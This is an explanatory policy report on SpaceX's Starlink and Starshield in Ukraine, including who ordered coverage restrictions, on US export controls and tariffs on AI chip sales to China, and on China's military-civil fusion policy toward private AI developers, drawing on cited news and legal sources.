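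The network needs each terminal's location so that a satellite can point a beam at it. The operator can also use that information to refuse service to particular terminals, inside particular borders or above a particular speed, by changing software.

Starlink had 2.3 million subscribers in 2023 and 8.9 million in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). It had 13.6 million at the end of September 2026, according to Keith's *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* (2026). Businesses and governments provided $1.81 billion (42%) of the $4.29 billion that SpaceX earned from connectivity in the second quarter, SiliconANGLE reported. That category includes airlines as well as armies, so the government share is smaller. The US government provided a fifth of the whole company's 2025 revenue,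 which includes rocket launches, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Ready to Go Public in Massive IPO*.

### What Starshield changes

SpaceX uses the name Starshield for two arrangements. In one, a government rents a service with military terminals and special terms. In the other, SpaceX builds satellites for the government to own. *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (Washington Technology, 2026) lists target tracking and reconnaissance among the uses of these satellites.

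| | Starlink | Starshield as a service | Government-owned Starshield satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the satellites | SpaceX | Mainly SpaceX | The US government |
| Encryption | Commercial | Stronger options for sensitive data | Strong enough for classified data |
| Who runs the network | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX staff under military direction, in the plans for the new backbone |
| Who pays | Subscribers | The government | The government |

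In September 2023 Musk wrote that Starlink should stay civilian, and that the US government would own Starshield and the Space Force would control it. His description fits the government-owned satellites better than the service Ukraine uses, which SpaceX operates and the Pentagon pays for. Stronger encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, but whoever runs the network can still refuse to carry it.

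The largest government-owned project is the Space Data Network Backbone, which will connect sensors to weapons around the world. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Space Force awarded SpaceX $2.29 billion for it in May 2026 and wants a working prototype by the end of 2027. Three days after that award, the Space Force gave the company another $4.1 billion for satellites that track aircraft, according to Janes.

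### Who decided about coverage in Ukraine

| Date | What happened | Who decided | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | No coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack | Musk | Musk confirmed refusing to turn it on |
| Autumn 2022 | Coverage lost in part of Kherson region | Musk, according to unnamed sources | SpaceX disputes it |
| By February 2023 | Limits on using Starlink to control drones | SpaceX | Its president said so publicly |
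| June 2023 | US contract for service in Ukraine | The Pentagon | Confirmed, with the terms kept secret |
| February 2026 | Russian users blocked | SpaceX and Ukraine's government | Both confirmed it |
| October 2026 | Fast-moving terminals lost service | Musk or the White House | Sources contradict each other |
| November 2026 | A speed cap returned | Unknown | SpaceX says it changed nothing |

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian naval drones approached Russia's fleet. Isaacson soon corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had turned down an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

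The Kherson report is more serious because it describes the loss of a service that soldiers were already using. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, three people told Reuters that Musk instructed a senior engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops. Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive* adds that staff deactivated more than 100 terminals, that drone video cut out and that the encirclement failed. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. The Reuters investigation, reprinted in Daily Asian Age (2025), found that Ukrainian officials had made panicked calls to the Pentagon and received few explanations. Several sources support the outage, but the claim that Musk ordered it comes from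 three unnamed people.

SpaceX had asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Ukraine's Starlink service, and the Pentagon announced a contract in June 2023. The contract gave the US government a formal say over the service for the first time. Ukraine had less say than the US government because the Pentagon was the customer.

Russian troops used Starlink too, although SpaceX never officially sold it in Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), they obtained terminals through other countries, registered them to front men, and by the end of 2025 were fitting them to drones that could strike 80 kilometers behind the lines. SpaceX first imposed a speed limit, then worked with Kyiv on a "whitelist" that let only verified terminals connect in Ukraine. TechSpot reported that Musk wrote on February 1 that the steps against unauthorized Russian use seemed to have worked.

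Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometers in less than a week, its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023, according to The Insider's *No connection*. The timing suggests that the block helped, though an offensive depends on many other factors. The Institute for the Study of War gave more direct evidence, reporting that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines.

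### The speed caps of October and November 2026

Eight months later, on the night of October 13, Ukraine's own terminals on fast-moving drones lost their connection, and by October 15 they worked again only at speeds up to 160 kilometers per hour, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Ukraine reported full service on October 24, but its units recorded a cap of 161 kilometers per hour from November 9.

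Accounts differ on who made the October decision to limit Ukraine's access to Starshield. Two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Washington was reportedly pressing Kyiv at the time to stop striking Russian oil refineries. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites people familiar with the matter who attributed the decision to Musk. The Wall Street Journal also found that Musk had ordered the limits, and that President Trump later called to ask him to lift them, according to YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026). Trump said he did not believe that he or Musk was responsible, and the White House called the disruption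 a "technical malfunction".

A malfunction is the least convincing explanation. The cap equals 100 miles per hour, a round number that somebody probably chose. It also doesn't apply over land Ukraine holds, according to military sources cited in Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026). Faulty equipment would be unlikely to produce a limit that follows the front line, though a software error in an old restriction could. In November SpaceX told Axios that it had made no change, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026).

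The cap matters because Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly much faster than 161 kilometers per hour, so an interceptor that slows down to keep its connection can't catch one from behind. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said that many of these drones were getting past crews near the front and hitting electricity substations. He also said that Ukraine was still shooting down about 70% of Russia's fastest drones, presumably in places where the cap doesn't apply or with other weapons. Ukraine has not published an estimate of the deaths or damage the restrictions caused.

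If the White House ordered the October restrictions, the US government could control Starshield after all, and Ukraine's problem was dependence on Washington. If Musk ordered them, a supplier restricted a service that the Pentagon was paying for during a war, which should worry the US armed forces more. Musk suggested on November 18 that the government sets Starshield's limits, but YAC News also reports that he had linked the restrictions to the risk that Russia would destroy Starlink satellites. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons have told SpaceX to preserve its records, which might show who gave the order.

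### Why the Pentagon can't easily switch

A competitor would first need rockets. SpaceX first landed a booster in 2015 and first reused one in 2017. In 2025 it launched 11 of the 12 larger US national security missions. In its prospectus, SpaceX compares its launches, which cost tens of millions of dollars, with past ones that cost billions. This exaggerates the savings, since most older satellite rockets cost far less than a billion dollars, but SpaceX is still much cheaper for a company that needs to launch often.

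Starlink satellites last about five years, so keeping 9,600 in orbit means replacing about 1,920 a year. At 25 per rocket, that takes 77 launches a year, or about three every two weeks. SpaceX launches them on its own rockets at cost, while most competitors have to pay a launch provider.

Some of Starlink's competitors have paid SpaceX to launch their satellites. OneWeb, now owned by the French company Eutelsat, did so after it lost access to Russian rockets in 2022. It has more than 600 satellites and serves governments, including Ukraine's, but it has less capacity than Starlink and its terminals are generally bulkier and more expensive. In April 2025 Ukraine had fewer than 1,000 OneWeb terminals, compared with about 50,000 Starlink terminals. Amazon, which has also bought launches from SpaceX, announced a rival network in 2019 and launched its first production satellites in 2025. It plans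 more than 3,200. The European Union plans a secure network of about 290 satellites for around 2030.

Ukraine is considering alternatives but still hopes to sign a new Starshield deal by mid-2027, according to Newsroom America's *Space Force satellites cannot talk to each other* (2026). To switch a drone designed around Starshield to another system, an army would have to fit different antennas, check their weight and power use, and retrain its crews.

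The satellite backbone that SpaceX is building for the Pentagon can't communicate directly with some of the Pentagon's other satellites. The Space Force is considering 12 or 13 additional satellites to translate between them, at a cost of about $1 billion, or 44% of the original SpaceX award. *The Future of the Space Data Network* (Pearl, 2026) argues for open standards, so that equipment from several companies can work together. Adopting them early would be cheapest, because each incompatible satellite makes it more expensive to bring in another supplier.

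The Space Force has taken some steps to involve other companies. It chose Viasat to build the backbone's operations center, under a contract worth up to $450 million, so SpaceX won't supply every part. In *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*, Space Systems Command promises that other companies will receive awards in the coming year for the aircraft-tracking satellites. SpaceX will still have a head start on both projects.

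### Rockets, satellites, data centers and AI under one owner

SpaceX took over Musk's AI developer, xAI, on February 2, 2026. It now owns the rockets, the satellites, large data centers and Grok, the model that the Pentagon has used in its Maven targeting software. A drone's video could travel over SpaceX satellites to a SpaceX data center, where a SpaceX model could analyze it.

*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, both competitors of xAI. SpaceX's AI segment brought in $7.56 billion in revenue in the third quarter, more than half of the company's $14.6 billion. The connectivity segment brought in $5.25 billion, but its operating income of $2.37 billion equaled 85% of the company's total.

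Starlink's profits have helped cover losses in SpaceX's other businesses. In 2025 the AI segment lost $6.4 billion and the rocket business lost $657 million. According to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026), SpaceX planned to invest $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone. That is at least 15 times the value of the backbone award. The Pentagon benefits from this spending but has little influence over it.

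Musk has a great deal of control over SpaceX. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that one class of shares carries ten votes each and that Musk could elect a majority of the board after the company went public. Other shareholders could object to a decision about Ukraine but could not overrule it. Musk also co-directs Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of which weapons to develop over the next 10 to 20 years. The Pentagon has said that MITRE, the nonprofit running the study, applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. Those safeguards would have to be very broad, since recommendations for more drones, satellites or AI could all benefit SpaceX.

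The government has more financial leverage over SpaceX than it had over Anthropic, because it provides a much larger share of SpaceX's revenue, but that leverage is harder to use. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, but a ban on SpaceX would also disrupt its launches and satellites. When Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a quarrel in June 2025, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then backed down within hours. A government review then found most of SpaceX's contracts too important to cancel, according to The Wall Street Journal.

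### Is a shared network worth the dependence?

Consumers save the armed forces a great deal of money. At the second-quarter average of $66 a month, 13.6 million subscribers would pay about $900 million a month, which would cover the backbone award in two and a half months. Their constant use also tests the network, and their demand gives SpaceX a reason to keep launching better satellites. In 2022, Ukraine's alternative to Starlink was much worse communications, and no government could have built an equivalent in time.

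Those same customers give the owner a reason to limit military use. If Russia attacked the satellites because Ukrainian drones relied on them, households and airlines around the world could lose service. Losing a few satellites would do little harm to a network of thousands, but debris from an attack could endanger many more. Musk's stated concern about this may be sincere and still conflict with what an army needs. The owner of this mainly civilian network may be able to restrict soldiers' use of it, whereas the government owned the GPS satellites and could restrict civilian use.

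Buying its own satellites is a reasonable compromise for the United States. It costs far less than developing them from nothing, and it lets the government put an officer in charge of the people who run them. The government would still need SpaceX to launch replacements and update the software, so owning the satellites protects it better against a sudden refusal than against a long dispute.

Renting leaves the armed forces more exposed. After the 2022 disputes over Ukraine, the Space Force set up a reserve program to guarantee access to commercial satellites in wartime. According to YAC News, the program has so far signed contracts only with companies that monitor objects in space, and none for communications. A communications contract could require notice before any restriction and name the official who may order one. Allies would also need those rights in their own contracts, because a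 guarantee to the Pentagon would not help Ukraine if the Pentagon wanted the service limited.

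## AI chip sales to China: export revenue against denial to a rival

SpaceX could keep Russian soldiers off Starlink because every terminal has to connect to the company's satellites. An AI chip works without connecting to its maker, so a government that wants to keep it from a rival has to stop the sale. The US government has tried to do this since October 2022 with export controls, which require a license to sell certain goods abroad. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has lobbied for permission to sell more of them to China.

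The US government has tightened, loosened and again tightened its controls on AI chip exports to China, and in 2025 it began asking for part of the revenue. By early December 2026, companies could apply to sell China an older chip, the H200, if they paid a 25% tariff. But Nvidia had stopped shipping it, China was blocking most deliveries, and Congress was close to banning sales of newer chips.

### What counts as a restricted chip

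The controls score chips by "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

Chips can calculate with longer, more precise numbers or with shorter ones. The H200 carries out about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 990 × 16 = 15,840. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

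Since 2023, a data center chip has needed a US export license for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Less powerful chips can also need one if they pack a lot of computing into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to replace a large one.

Separate limits determine how likely the license is to be granted. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department considers applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored data, matters most when a finished model is answering questions. For chips above either limit, the department presumes it will refuse the application.

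| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

The 21,000 limit is just above the MI325X's figure, which suggests that officials decided which products to allow and then set the number to fit. The table also shows why officials have argued over the H20. It has 15% of the H200's computing power but 83% of its memory bandwidth, so it is quite good for running a large model but poor for training one.

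### From a ban to a share of the sales

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but did AI calculations about as fast as the originals. In October 2023 the U.S. government dropped the connection-speed test and introduced the current TPP limit. It also blacklisted two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, so that factories would need a license to make chips for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limit.

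In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales as well. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China. He said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. The share was worth very little because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, which would make the government's 15% share about $7.5 million.

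Trump then offered China a much better chip for a larger share. In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The January 2026 rule put this into practice with several conditions:

- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers.
- Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
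- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was now the main obstacle to sales. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

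Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Either the count is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold.

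The halt came in the same week as a new rule and a leadership crisis. Jensen Huang had resigned on November 12 over a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials allege that she is a Chinese spy, and prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips to China, which the company denies. Colette Kress, his interim replacement, did not explain why the shipments had stopped or say whether they would resume. Nvidia has since rehired Jensen Huang.

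### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data center in another country. Washington accidentally made this easier in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing system left over from the Biden administration. Some sellers took this to mean that they could supply Chinese companies' overseas branches. The Commerce Department corrected them a year later. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that the license requirement for companies headquartered in China also covers their branches abroad. Nobody knows how many chips the branches had bought by then, and the guidance did not require data centers to stop using them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

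In November the government restricted renting too. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already provided more than this have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license because officials consider the smuggling risk there high, but American companies' own facilities are exempt.

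The limit outside China is strict compared with what the government allows inside the country. A company that received 10,000 licensed H200s has 158 million in total processing performance (TPP) in China, 13 times the amount that now triggers a license requirement elsewhere.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, also took the unusual step of issuing a rule it had not written. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this before.

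Congress is trying to take some of these decisions away from the administration. By December 9, the House had put three export control bills into its final version of the annual defense policy bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips to make smuggling harder (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The Match Act targets chipmaking equipment, including machines from allied countries. Neither chamber had passed the final bill. In 2025, Nvidia had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, with White House support.

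### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's sales to China grew during the first years of the controls, but much more slowly than its sales elsewhere. These figures come from its annual reports and include chips for video games:

| Fiscal year, ending in January | Revenue from China ($ billion) | Total revenue ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 26% |
| 2023 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 21% |
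| 2024 | 10.3 | 60.9 | 17% |
| 2025 | 17.1 | 130.5 | 13% |

China's falling share of Nvidia's revenue overstates the effect of the export controls, because American cloud companies were buying so many chips that the share would have fallen anyway. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. The company's forecast for the next quarter includes no such sales.

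Huang argues that the revenue Nvidia loses in China goes to its competitors. If ByteDance can't buy from Nvidia, it buys from Huawei, which makes the leading Chinese alternative, and Huawei can spend the revenue on a better chip. Huang told an interviewer in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The history of the microchip gives his argument some support. Orders for the Minuteman II missile gave American manufacturers the practice that made their chips cheap, and a protected home market could do the same for Huawei.

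He also argues that chip sales give the US government leverage, because it can threaten to cut off Chinese developers as long as they depend on American chips. Developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs with Nvidia's software, so switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code.

Whether Nvidia's sales to China would hold Huawei back depends on what limits Huawei's production. If Huawei could make more chips but lacked customers, competition from Nvidia would hurt it. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Chinese companies will buy Nvidia's H200 in addition to Huawei's chips, which will add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. The available evidence favors the second case in the short run, because American controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many advanced chips China can produce. Huang's argument is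 stronger over ten years, because higher profits would help Chinese companies build their own equipment.

A more immediate problem for the leverage argument is that Beijing is also aware of this dependence. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. Washington gains little leverage from chips that China blocks. A threat to cut off sales also loses force each time Washington makes it, and Chinese buyers have seen it ban the H20, allow it again and then offer the H200.

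Nvidia might lose more revenue than its direct sales to China suggest. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on rented chips could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year. That would be 10% to 14% of data center sales at the latest quarterly rate, and the forecast implies that most Chinese demand reaches Nvidia through other countries. But Kress pointed to a backlog of orders for newer chips and said overall revenue would not suffer. If other customers are waiting for every chip Nvidia can make, refusing to sell to China costs the company little, so Huang's revenue argument is weakest when demand for AI chips is this strong.

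### The case for denial

Supporters of the controls focus on compute because advanced chips are harder for China to copy than data and algorithms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that models trained with large amounts of compute could help China develop weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, and spread disinformation.

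The January rule is meant to allow chip sales to Chinese civilians while denying the chips to the army. It prohibits military users and requires buyers to screen their customers. Screening can stop the army from renting compute, but it can't stop the army from using models that civilian companies train on the chips and release publicly. If an internet company with no military customers used 10,000 licensed H200s to train a model and published the weights, the Chinese army could download the model and run it on its own computers. The army would then benefit from the chips even though every seller and buyer had obeyed the rules.

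The November rule has a weaker version of the same problem. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests videos or products, because officials think these pose less of a threat. The chips that run them can also train a language model, so the exemption works only if someone checks how the chips are used.

The argument for denial also has limits, because withholding H200s does little to stop China from using AI in many existing weapons. A drone that recognizes vehicles needs only a small chip, and running a trained model for a few thousand military staff takes far less compute than training one. Withholding the chips should matter more for training the most capable models and for running them on a huge scale, for example when thousands of AI agents search foreign networks for flaws.

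The quantities are large enough to matter for those purposes. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would match the computing power of about 264,000 B200s, which is more chips than xAI had at its Memphis site in mid-2025.

### Have the controls worked?

Researchers cannot observe how China would have developed if it could have bought any chip it wanted, so they have to rely on partial evidence about smuggling, chip production and the compute that Chinese developers have.

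CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 halt of April 2025. These estimates show that smugglers are evading the controls, but not how many chips China would have bought legally without them. If Chinese companies would otherwise have bought a million, 140,000 smuggled chips would still leave them far short.

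Rented compute is even harder to count. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, but it does not describe the signs. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, suggested that the training may have taken place in data centers outside China, which could have been legal at the time. If the report is right, the controls on physical shipments raised costs and caused delays but did not stop Chinese developers from using the best chips.

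China's production is still small beside Nvidia's. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and a smaller percentage in later years because Nvidia was improving faster. The controls on equipment probably explain much of this gap, but not all of it, since China was behind in chipmaking long before 2022. None of these figures isolates the effect of refusing to sell China finished chips. That refusal may have increased Chinese production by giving Huawei more customers.

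Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the total computing performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have good reasons to hide their largest machines. American companies also spend far more on data centers, so they would lead even without export controls.

Some of the most direct evidence of how the export controls affected China's AI industry comes from its developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to avoid the 2022 limits. The ban evidently constrained DeepSeek, but the company also benefited from the loophole in it. One developer's experience is not enough to judge how much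 the controls slowed the whole industry.

The H200 decision is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of American export controls. Washington relaxed its controls on the chip in January 2026, and if they had been the only limit on sales, Chinese purchases should have risen quickly. Exports were still minimal six months later, so Beijing's import limits must have become the tighter restriction. This does not prove that the American controls had been pointless, since China may have restricted imports because the controls had convinced it that American supplies were unreliable. China may also have expected its own chips to improve. Anyone measuring China's access to chips after mid-2025 has to separate the effects of American and Chinese policy.

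The export controls have probably made frontier AI more expensive for Chinese developers and limited how widely they can run it, but the evidence is too weak to quantify the delay. The case for withholding Blackwell chips is still good, since Nvidia can sell them elsewhere and China cannot yet make enough equivalents. The arguments for and against withholding the H200 are more evenly balanced.

### When the government takes a cut

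The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids charging fees for export license applications. To avoid both bans, the government taxes the chips when they enter the country. H200s are made in Taiwan and shipped to the United States, where Nvidia pays a 25% tariff and a laboratory tests them before they are sent to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the easier license review appears to be tied to chips that have gone through this process.

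If the tariff applied to the full sale price, $2.4 billion of sales would have brought in about $600 million, or 0.04% of the $1.45 trillion the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2027. If each of the ten Chinese companies that Washington approved bought 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000, the government would collect $6.25 billion, less than half a percent of that request. Revenue this small should not, by itself, lead a government to endanger its security.

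A share of the sales can still affect decisions at the margin. Let b be the national benefit of selling one more chip, such as greater leverage over China, and h the expected harm to security. A government that considered only these would approve the sale if b > h. If it also collects a tariff rate t on a price p, it gains from the sale if

b + tp > h.

At 25% of $25,000, the extra term is $6,250 per chip. Officials who counted it would approve some sales that do more harm than good, as long as the net harm was below $6,250 per chip. They would still refuse to sell a chip they considered truly dangerous.

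A good pollution tax discourages a harmful activity, raises money to repair the damage, and charges more when the harm is greater. A defender of the tariff could argue that it does the first two, but it is the same whether the chip goes to an online shop or to a company with close ties to the army, and a few thousand dollars would not undo a successful cyberattack.

The larger danger is that chips become something to bargain with. Trump offered the H200 after a summit with Xi, and once the offer was part of wider negotiations, withdrawing it could endanger other parts of a deal. There are signs that this affected the officials responsible for judging the risk. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Their account does not show that the tariff motivated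 him, and he may simply have been carrying out the president's policy. But an office under pressure to approve sales is less likely to investigate a questionable buyer.

Allowing these sales also makes it harder for the United States to ask allies to give up their own. It wants the Netherlands to stop ASML, the country's largest technology company, from selling some chipmaking machines to China. The Dutch government can reply that the United States lets its own company sell AI chips to China and takes a quarter of the proceeds.

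The November rule shows that the government has been willing to give up commercial benefits. However, it collected no tariff on the sales it restricted, because chips shipped straight from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia never enter the United States. The administration did not tighten the rules on H200 sales, from which it takes a share. Another good explanation for the difference is that the H200 is an older chip, and the overseas data centers could offer Chinese customers much newer ones.

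Congress could remove the conflict by setting the performance limits itself or by ending the tariff on licensed chips. The AI Overwatch Act would set the limit for Blackwell-class chips, but Washington still allows H200 sales case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Unless Congress changes that too, the administration will keep deciding whether to approve sales on which the government collects 25%.

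## China's military-civil fusion and its private AI companies

US export rules try to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military while letting some Chinese companies buy them. But China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to make civilian technology, companies and infrastructure serve the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and to make military technology useful to the civilian economy.

The policy gives the state a lot of authority over private AI developers, but it is less clear how much the PLA has gained from it. State-owned companies still receive most of the money from the PLA's published AI contracts. The PLA also doesn't need the policy to get Alibaba's Qwen models, because it can download them, as the American rental company Airbnb does.

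### The policy and its instruments

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has since made it central to defense policy. In 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission under Xi to coordinate it. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their aims have not changed, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

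Procurement is the most visible tool of military-civil fusion. The PLA has opened more of its bidding to civilian companies, and registered suppliers can get subsidies. A small public contract can also lead to more profitable ones that the PLA awards by invitation.

The party also works inside companies. Chinese law requires companies to let the party set up branches, and most large private companies have one. A branch helps officials learn what a company is doing and pass on the party's wishes, though it does not usually run the business.

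Chinese law also lets the state compel companies to help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defense mobilization lets the state requisition civilian property, which could include a data center. The laws do not show how often officials use these powers on AI developers, but a company would be unlikely to defeat such a demand in court.

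State investment funds have recently become more important. DeepSeek, whose founder Liang Wenfeng had refused outside money for years, raised more than $7 billion in June 2026. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up, according to *DeepSeek Lands $7.4B But State Fund Claims Sole Voting Rights*. Only a state AI fund could invest directly and vote. It reportedly invested about 1 billion yuan (roughly $140 million), which would be a stake of about 0.3% if DeepSeek was worth $45 billion, the low end of the range Fortune (2026) reported in May. The fund can't outvote Liang, but its stake makes the state a formal part-owner.

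Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has also taken money from state-backed funds and a state-owned telecom company, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026).

The state also influences who gets compute. It decides which companies may import Nvidia's H200 chips and is pushing state-owned companies to build more data centers. According to the Cairo Review, the government plans to buy and lease compute and direct its use nationally under the latest five-year plan.

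### Steering a company without owning it

A state can steer a company by changing what is profitable or allowed, while leaving its managers in place. An owner, by contrast, can replace the managers and has to cover the company's losses. If Beijing wanted DeepSeek to improve military translation, for example, it could offer a contract, extra chips or quicker permission to license its models abroad, and DeepSeek's engineers would still work for Liang.

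Beijing has good reasons to stop short of nationalizing its AI developers. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized developer could lose its best researchers and slow down as managers spent more time answering to officials. Privileged access to state compute might not make up for that. Foreign customers might also leave, since many already worry about the Chinese government's influence.

Beijing seems to worry about losing AI talent. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for AI Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek* describes reports that the government has stopped some AI staff from going abroad, where American and European companies might hire them. Neither company has confirmed this. If the reports are true, the restrictions could discourage Chinese researchers overseas from coming home.

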